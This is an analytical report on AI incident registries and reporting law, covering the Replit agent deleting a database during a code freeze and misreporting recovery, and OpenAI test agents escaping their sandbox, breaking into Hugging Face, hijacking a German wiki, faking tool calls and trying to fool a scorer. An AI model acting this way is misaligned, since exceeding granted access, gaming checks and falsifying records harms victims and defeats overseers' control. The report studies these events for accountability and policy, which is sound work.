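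NDTV reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend and started work on a planning mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that customers still could not truly enforce a freeze.

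Most of the four questions have clear answers here. Nobody asked for the deletion. Lemkin had forbidden it in words, but the software gave the agent the access to do it. SaaStr temporarily lost its data and spent time recovering it. Replit's shared database made the deletion possible, and Lemkin had put real records into an experimental app. On these facts, the case is an accident, and nothing supports misuse. It also counts as loss of control if the EU code's definition is read literally, because Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent. The *Playbook* would rank it only as a deviation.

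### What the agent's apology can establish

Much of the coverage relied on the agent's confession, including the phrase "catastrophic failure on my part". But a language model will produce an explanation for almost anything when asked, and the explanation need not match what happened inside the model. Lemkin's question also already contained the accusation. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". He also found lies or half-truths in an apology email the agent had written earlier at his request.

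It is therefore unclear why the agent deleted the database. The ban may have been in the text it was working from and the agent overrode it, the warnings may have dropped out of that text, or the agent may not have recognised its command as a change. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also thought "production" a grand word for the database of a quickly built trial project. The deletion itself is well established, because Masad's own post confirms that the agent deleted production data.

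The false claim about recovery is just as ambiguous. SaaStr accused the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also reported that the agent could not see the documentation on backups. The agent could therefore have told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it did not know otherwise. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's statements. A registry that records the claim as deception has chosen one of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

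### Entries that record harm

The OECD defines an incident by the harm that results, so the deletion qualifies as harm to property whatever caused it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies that definition automatically to clusters of news stories. In 2026, its listing contained about 18,712 incidents and hazards. The entries carry a notice that they should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members.

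The monitor's entry on the case, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), codes the harm as economic or property damage and reputational damage, and the affected party as business. Other fields cover the industry, the business function, the system's task and the OECD principles at stake, such as accountability and safety. No field records who wanted the harmful act or whether the system broke an instruction, and the ban on changes appears only in the summary.

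A short machine-written explanation accompanies these codes and is less reliable than they are. It attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse" and refers to "permanent data loss". "Misuse" is wrong here unless it means running a tool where it should not run, which is what the *AIR 2024* survey meant by "operational misuses". The loss was not permanent, since Lemkin got his data back. The international registry may have picked up that mistake from press coverage, because Analytics India Magazine had repeated the agent's false statement that the operation could not be reversed.

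The summary also describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin complained about made-up data earlier in the experiment, before the agent deleted anything. Those fabrications were a separate problem and could not have covered up the deletion.

The explanations also vary between similar cases. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the same two harm types as the Replit entry but attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Searching the explanations for misuse would therefore find only the Replit case, and searching for autonomous behaviour could find only PocketOS, although in both cases an agent deleted a customer's records.

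Some entries in the monitor also show an autonomy level, but the Replit and PocketOS entries do not. An entry on students who cheat in exams with AI-enabled smart glasses records high autonomy with the "human-out-of-the-loop". This is odd, because the student puts on the glasses, looks at a question and copies the answer.

The harm framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes damage in more detail. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It also sorts harms into categories such as physical safety, financial loss and violations of human rights, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Nobody has applied it to the Replit case. The deletion would probably count as tangible harm that occurred, but its category is less obvious. SaaStr recovered its records and Replit offered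 a refund, so most of the remaining loss was Lemkin's time.

### Entries that record cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. No taxonomy yet covers the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The database lists the Replit case as *Incident 1152*, drawing on five news reports. The entry has only one set of codes, which is from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was assigned by a machine.

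MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields, and the entry fills in all of them:

- entity, meaning who or what appears as the main cause: AI
- intent, meaning whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal: unintentional
- timing, meaning the stage at which the event occurred: post-deployment

These codes are defensible and rule out misuse more clearly than the OECD's explanation does. But the entity field is limited to one main cause, and "AI" leaves out Replit's decision to connect an experimental agent to live data. The same three codes would also fit an agent that had not been banned from making changes and deleted a database because it misread an ambiguous request, so the causal taxonomy doesn't show that anyone had tried to prevent this accident.

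MIT's second taxonomy sorts events into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues class it as a taxonomy of harm, but the code for this case, "lack of capability or robustness", describes a cause. None of the MIT fields records the lost data. The code also implies that a more capable system would have obeyed, which treats the agent's behaviour as an error when that question is still open. MIT's AI Incident Tracker recodes the incident database's records with the same two taxonomies and adds a rating for the severity of harm.

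The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy would handle the uncertainty better. It records a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". For Replit, an annotator could enter code generation as a known goal and a missed instruction as a potential cause, but the entry has no GMF codes.

The description in *Incident 1152* gives more detail than its codes, including the freeze, the repeated instructions and the false claim about rollback. The list of parties is less careful, because it names the system itself, "Replit AI agent", among the system's alleged developers and deployers. Readers looking for comparable events have to rely mainly on an editor's note, which points to a case in which Google's Gemini command-line tool deleted a user's files. The database's automatic search for similar text instead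 returns incidents about a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) tries to record how agents fail. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Separate fields cover the agent's role, its autonomy, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered real harm. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

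The registry codes Replit as "semi-autonomous" because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had given it. It also records real data loss. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers showed could be used to leak data through a crafted email. They code that case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The AI Incident Database and the OECD could both describe this difference in prose, but this registry has a required field for it.

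The registry's guardrail fields, which cover what controls were in place and whether the agent got past them, come closest to recording a broken instruction. However, the sources gave no outcome for the controls in 390 of the 487 records, and an instruction in capital letters is a guardrail only in a weak sense. The registry also maps its records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a security organisation. One of these, "tool misuse", covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. This fits Replit well because the agent had access to the database, but it adds another meaning of "misuse", in which the agent does the misusing.

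| Scheme | What it classifies | Replit case | Place for a broken instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Harm, sector and affected parties | Economic or property harm; reputational harm | Free text only |
| CSET harm framework | Type of harm, and whether it occurred | Not coded; probably tangible harm that occurred | No dedicated field |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | None |
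| MIT domain taxonomy | Area of risk | Lack of capability or robustness | None |
| GMF | Goal, method and technical cause | Not coded | Only as a possible cause |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent's role, mechanism and outcome | Semi-autonomous; real data loss | Partly, under guardrails |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Evidence of misalignment or concealment | Counted as several incidents | Part of the test for inclusion |

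The registry can also be used to roughly estimate how many agent incidents happen without an attacker, though the estimate depends on what counts as an incident. Failures with no attacker make up 92 of all 487 records (19%), but 87 of the 184 that involved real harm (47%). The shares differ because 285 records are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted and real harm followed, 34 of 81 (42%) had no attacker.

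Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of this as a rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. They also caution against concluding from the generative-agent records that autonomy is dangerous. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers reporting flaws, who seldom harm anyone.

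### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Observatory is the only one of these projects that treats disobedience as a reason to record an event. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which describes the method, argues that news-based registries miss technical incidents with no human story and can take months to add an event. The project therefore looked for incidents on the social network X, where people post screenshots of their conversations with AI systems.

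The team searched for posts that mentioned AI along with scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. To be kept, a post had to score at least 5, which required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and for which a mundane explanation was less plausible. Jailbreaks and deliberate misuse were meant to score close to zero, and the team instructed the model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. That left 895 posts, which the team merged into 698 incidents.

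Almost three-quarters of those incidents, 516, scored exactly 5. Only one, in which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9. The team judged that strategic misalignment explained the attack better than malicious prompting did, though Shambaugh had not ruled out human involvement.

The number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. More talk about AI therefore does not explain the whole rise in incidents. The rise could still reflect wider use of agents or a greater readiness to post good evidence, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge. Several widely used agents came out during those months.

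The more recent figure of over 300 incidents in July 2026 should be read with the same care. The News International called it a record and gave a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far. But the paper had counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, July was at most slightly above that earlier peak. June was well below it, so the doubling in one month looks more like large swings than steady growth.

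X also shapes what the Observatory can find. An incident enters the count only if someone notices it and thinks it worth publishing. The Observatory believes its totals are too low for this reason, and it is probably right, since most companies would not post a transcript of their own agent's failure. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, as Eastern Eye (2026) reported, so the count will consist mostly of cases involving coding agents, whatever agents are doing in hospitals or banks.

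The name for these incidents has also changed. The paper calls the 698 cases "scheming-related incidents". It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but "scheming-related" also includes behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. Its charts call the same cases "misalignment incidents". By the summer, press reports of the Observatory's figures were calling them loss of control incidents. A system falsely telling its user that it has saved a file could count as a scheming-related incident, but few people would expect a count of loss of control incidents to include it.

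### What counts as one incident

The Replit case shows how hard it is to count events from posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite it as an example of an incident first reported on X. The incident happened in July 2025, three months before their data begins, but five posts about Replit from October 2025 to January 2026 passed the scoring stage. Software grouped the five posts together. On review, the team decided that the group mixed different events and split it into five incidents.

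By the paper's own description, that split was too generous. The first post concerns a production database with more than 1,200 executive records that was deleted during a code freeze, so it is plainly Lemkin's. The third is a later report of the same deletion. The second is a round-up of destructive behaviour by several companies' agents. The last two describe Replit wiping a codebase during a test run and lying about it, which the paper treats as a separate event. But one of the five news reports under *Incident 1152* describes Lemkin's case in nearly the same words, so these two posts may also be about it.

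Five incidents out of 698 barely affect the total, but the review that produced them was supposed to catch such errors. The team treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign that posts concerned different events, and the Replit posts spanned 93. Yet it kept eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory as one incident, though they spanned 90 days. The paper calls this stage "manual review", although it lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

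Merging posts about the same incident does work for the most famous cases. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to a user named Summer Yue, and the Observatory counted the 112 posts about it as one incident. Counted separately, those posts would have added more to the total than the whole first month of data.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because its unit is in effect a news story, while the Observatory's is close to a social media post. When newspapers reported the Observatory's July figures, the monitor recorded more than 300 alleged events as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), with "psychological" and "public interest" as its harm types. The entry's explanation also refers to injury to people through cyberattacks, whereas The News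 International had reported that most of the incidents caused no significant harm.

Other registries have explicit rules for this. The AI Incident Database groups events with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" under the first one reported. The Agent Incident Registry gives one record to a whole attack campaign, however many victims it has. Sidhu and colleagues say there is no agreement on whether a failure that recurs in many places is one incident or many. Totals from different registries therefore cannot be compared without converting them to a common unit, and no registry publishes a way to do that.

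### How often coders agree

There is little evidence on whether two people would code the same incident the same way. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records, but because that person could see the existing labels, the team chose not to report an agreement figure. They marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the registry. The share of agent-caused records with real harm could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how those cases are resolved.

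The Observatory tested agreement on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post from 0 to 9 and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This level is usually called "substantial". Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus. The higher score doesn't quite show that the model did better than the experts, because a consensus of two people is a steadier target than either person alone.

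This kind of kappa is also a poor guide to the Observatory's totals. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here *i* and *j* are the two scores and *k* is the number of possible scores, 10. A gap of nine points has a weight of 1, and a gap of one point 1/81. Two coders could therefore disagree repeatedly about whether a post deserves a 4 or a 5 and still have a high kappa, even though that point determines whether the post counts. If the threshold had been 6, the Observatory would have found 182 incidents instead of 698. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the scored posts in the real data qualified.

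### Ordinary errors or early warnings

Critics worry that such counts treat ordinary software faults as evidence of runaway AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. They accept that the line between being "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred, and that the most harmful cases are the hardest to attribute to scheming.

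In one of those cases, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs. It had badly misunderstood the request, but nobody had told it to leave the drive alone. In another, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. The stranger had manipulated it into paying, which makes the case at least partly misuse. Both cases are in the Observatory's data, though neither is good evidence that an AI system was resisting control.

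The reply is that a disobeyed instruction matters whatever the reason for it. For many agents, as for Lemkin's, a written instruction is the only safeguard against a harmful action, and if agents often ignore such instructions, that safeguard does not work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their count to near-miss reporting in aviation. They argue that the harm has been mild mainly because today's agents work with code and files, which people can often restore, and that the same tendencies would do more damage in a power grid or a bank. *Signals in the Noise* presents the results as proof that public sources can reveal this behaviour at scale, but acknowledges that such sources have limits.

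Some cases support the reply better than Replit does. Summer Yue's agent kept going despite several commands to stop. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. A third could not delete certain files and looked for a method that nobody had blocked. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation in these cases, because each agent had met a clear refusal or barrier and kept going. But the evidence for them consists of screenshots and users' reports, and the Observatory did not routinely contact the people involved.

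The two sides are partly arguing about different facts. A coder can often establish from a transcript whether an agent broke an explicit instruction, but usually not why. A registry could record the breach without guessing at the reason, and it would then include Replit and the inbox deletion but leave out Antigravity's misreading. None of the schemes in the table does this. The Observatory comes closest, but it combines the breach with a judgement about whether the behaviour looks like scheming, so readers cannot tell from its total how many instructions agents broke.

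Counting breaches separately would answer most of the complaint about ordinary errors, because it would not require any claim about an agent's goals. The count alone would not show whether agents are becoming less obedient, since that also depends on how many instructions they followed, and only the companies that run the agents have those records.

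## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the laws on reporting

Companies usually keep private the transcripts that show whether an agent broke its instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, OpenAI did give outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, and it published a long technical report. People now mostly agree on the main events but disagree about what kind of incident it was and whether any law obliged OpenAI to report it.

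### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into software through a known flaw. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. They were told to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

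OpenAI wrote in its own August 2026 report that each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. METR estimates that an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, powered the rest.

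Many of the tasks were unintentionally unsolvable. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another on an internal server that supplied software packages and started using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

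The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

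That search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the "workers" that process its datasets, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, and a few of them assigned work to the others. The agents also used a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and somebody's account at another outside service as staging posts.

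OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking and says they were looking for the solutions online. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and reached a slightly different conclusion: about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had little time to check this classification, and the two aims overlap. The distinction still matters legally, because stealing answers is cheating, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is preparing to deceive.

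The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognized that they were crossing a limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but also that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. It continued. METR found one agent that refused to join. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

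The transcripts were far too long for METR's team of three to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. METR warns that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, which may have made the agents look better than they should. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of both, although OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and others to validate key findings.

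### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had about two months of warning. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to reach the internet through the package server. Within a week, agents were leaving one another notes on that server. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

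A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, when agents scanned OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the package server offline. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

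At this point OpenAI responded in a way that suited a security vulnerability, telling the server software's developer about the flaw and blocking the routes the agents had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of agents coordinating. A model that was still running, and that had trained while the first message board existed, rebuilt the board within about two days. Anselm Küsters (2026), in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, argues that fixing a specific flaw is no longer enough when a system can find another route to the same result.

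Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had cheated and probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often during the relevant training runs. Some of these attempts had succeeded and earned a reward, which made similar attempts more likely. OpenAI now concedes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan. Before July, it was not clear who at the company should handle a report about agents leaving one another notes.

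Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure in a separate test. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

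OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Küsters is less confident about this kind of monitoring. He argues that investigators can find incriminating passages afterwards because they know what to look for, but a live alarm has to pick them out of millions of transcripts without overwhelming staff with false alerts.

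### A dormant German wiki

OpenAI agents had already taken over an outside website that spring. Simon Willison, a software developer, summarised the timeline from the researchers who uncovered the takeover. On 24 May, agents began posting lists of links to DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. A human moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents created backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

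The agents used the wiki to pass messages to one another, much as they used the package server. They made roughly 18,000 posts, and nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable damage, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The wiki's moderator did lose time. The backup copies are the clearest sign in either case of agents working around a person who was trying to undo their actions, although that person did not work for their operator.

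It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Willison presumes the activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI had shut the agents down, which would mean somebody there knew by then. TNW reports that none of OpenAI's monitoring caught the takeover and that outside researchers found it. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks before OpenAI confirmed it in September, and only after a Reuters story. A legal duty to report without delay is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows when it learned of the event.

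OpenAI explained that it had classified the event differently. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said it had considered the wiki takeover "an instance of misalignment" like others it had already described in public, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. OpenAI's label may well be accurate, though the website's owner would probably have called the takeover an intrusion. OpenAI treated it as a research finding, which a company can publish whenever it likes.

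The OECD's incident monitor lists the takeover of a German wiki three times, with two wrong years and three different explanations. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) attributes the harm to the agents' "use and malfunction" and dates the start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to the spring of 2024 and records harm to property. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the takeover with the Hugging Face attack and attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse".

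### Accident, loss of control or cyberattack

The four questions have fairly clear answers for the Hugging Face attack. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to carry it out. The agents crossed at least two limits: they were supposed to stay offline and to attack only their assigned targets. Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. OpenAI's decisions made the attack possible. The company gave agents with reduced safeguards access to a shared server, and it restarted the tests two days after learning that agents had taken over that server.

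These answers rule out misuse and make a good case for calling the attack an accident. OpenAI intended to take a measurement, and the break-in happened because its containment was faulty and its test included tasks that nobody could complete. Treating the attack as an accident favours engineering remedies, and OpenAI has promised many, including stricter isolation, several independent barriers and faster ways to halt a test. But "accident" also suggests that the agents entered Hugging Face by mistake, when they had written that it was off limits. Better containment would have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have had the tendency that led to it.

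The case for calling this loss of control rests on that tendency. OpenAI could not "reliably direct" these agents, which is enough under the EU code of practice. They took administrator control of the package server, lost it when OpenAI rebuilt the server, and took it again. By 19 July, agents in another test had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. For about a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI didn't know that it needed to stop the agents.

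But once OpenAI knew, it could stop the agents. Responders halted the tests shortly after investigating the 19 July alert, and early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The attack therefore does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, and the *Playbook* would probably rank it as a deviation. The UN panel's more cautious finding about risk factors is easier to defend.

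The attack is evidence of propensity as well as capability, because the agents chose a victim that nobody had named. OpenAI argues that this propensity depends heavily on the setting. In later experiments with ExploitGym, it found that the models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from them. If they hold up, the risk is concentrated in tests and internal research where companies remove safeguards on purpose.

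For Hugging Face, the incident was a cyberattack. Somebody had used stolen credentials, planted a malicious dataset and moved between internal systems over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios. It would have had to do the same work after an attack by a criminal gang. "Cyberattack" describes what happened to the victim, so it can be used alongside either of the other labels. It misleads only in schemes that file cyberattacks under malicious use, such as the International AI Safety Report's.

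*When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that under data-protection law in Britain and the EU, a company must report a breach of personal data on the same terms whether or not there was a human attacker. This helps companies like Hugging Face, which had to act before it could know who was responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify regulators, insurers and clients before it can tell whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

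### The EU's "serious incident"

Reporting duties for AI developers are newer than those for personal data and use different criteria. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers. The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories.

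| Provision | Hugging Face attack | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Very unlikely to apply | Does not apply |
| EU: breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible if personal data leaked | No sign of it |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Weak |
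| Commission guidance: cybersecurity breach | Applies | Doubtful |
| SB 53: access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights, causing death or injury | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SB 53: loss of control causing death or injury | Control arguably lost, nobody hurt | Control arguably lost, nobody hurt |
| SB 53: deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Disputed | Too little known |

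None of the EU's four harms depends on intent or on whether anyone was in control, so the same test applies to a break-in whether an agent did it unasked or a customer ordered it. Only serious harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack. The agents copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials and clean up its systems. But the Act sets no threshold for "serious", and it is debatable whether copying a company's files harms its property if the originals are left in place.

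*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes that the definition arguably does not cover the attack, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, describes the attack as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The CEPA article links to the Lawfare article in support of its reading, even though the two disagree.

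The best argument for a duty to report comes from outside the Act's definition. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so the Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The guidance isn't binding, as Fischer and Presta note, and a court could decide that the Commission had interpreted the four harms too broadly. OpenAI would still struggle to make that argument because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW. A company that uses the code to show that it complies with the Act would have to explain why it had ignored part of it.

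TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the wiki takeover fits neither of the code's categories cleanly. The agents filled an almost abandoned website with messages, which looks more like vandalism or spam than a security breach. It mattered because it showed that the agents had got out of their intended environment and were coordinating with one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A law that sorts events by harm gives little weight to an early warning of this kind, because the serious harm has not happened yet.

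### The exemption for research

Even if the harm were serious enough, the AI Act might not have required a report. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face attack probably falls within this exemption, because it arose from an internal test of an unreleased model. He adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. On his reading, the AI Office had no clear channel for receiving a report on what he calls the most consequential AI security incident so far.

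The exemption fits the research model well, since OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol much less well, because OpenAI sells that model. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and others retrieved rows from private datasets. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was the provider of a marketed model involved in a break-in. Its lawyers could reply that the tested version ran without the usual safeguards and so was not the version on sale, but OpenAI itself describes both as GPT-5.6.

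The exemption might also not apply because it excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents spent several days inside a real company's production systems. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one. A court would have to decide whether the exemption still covers a test that escapes into the real world.

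If Küsters is right, the exemption leaves a gap for incidents in testing before release. Developers test their most capable models at this stage, often with safeguards removed to see what the models can do. The research model attacked Hugging Face under these conditions. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He proposes that the Commission close the gap through the code of practice, further guidance or a dedicated mechanism for these incidents.

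OpenAI reported both events to the Commission anyway. A company may file a report as a precaution or to stay on good terms with its regulator, so the filings don't settle the legal question. TNW notes that nobody has explained which obligation the wiki report was meant to satisfy.

### California's deception clause

SB 53 comes closer to the vocabulary of misuse, accident and loss of control, since one of its four categories of reportable incident is loss of control of a frontier model. But that category applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. Two other categories also require harm that has already happened. One covers interference with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and the other covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

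In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) therefore tested the Hugging Face attack against the remaining category. It applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the attack met each condition, and doubted that it met them all.

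They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's investigation has since largely answered that question. At least a fifth of the agents in its transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents faked a tool call so that the record showed one command while they ran another.

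The law requires deception "against the frontier developer", and it is arguable whether the behaviour METR found qualifies. In the cases METR saw, agents tampered with transcripts to trick the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. A defence lawyer could argue that cheating on a test is different from subverting a company's controls. But the agents believed the scorer was OpenAI's and expected it to look for forbidden methods, which is a kind of monitoring. They also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including some of OpenAI's own.

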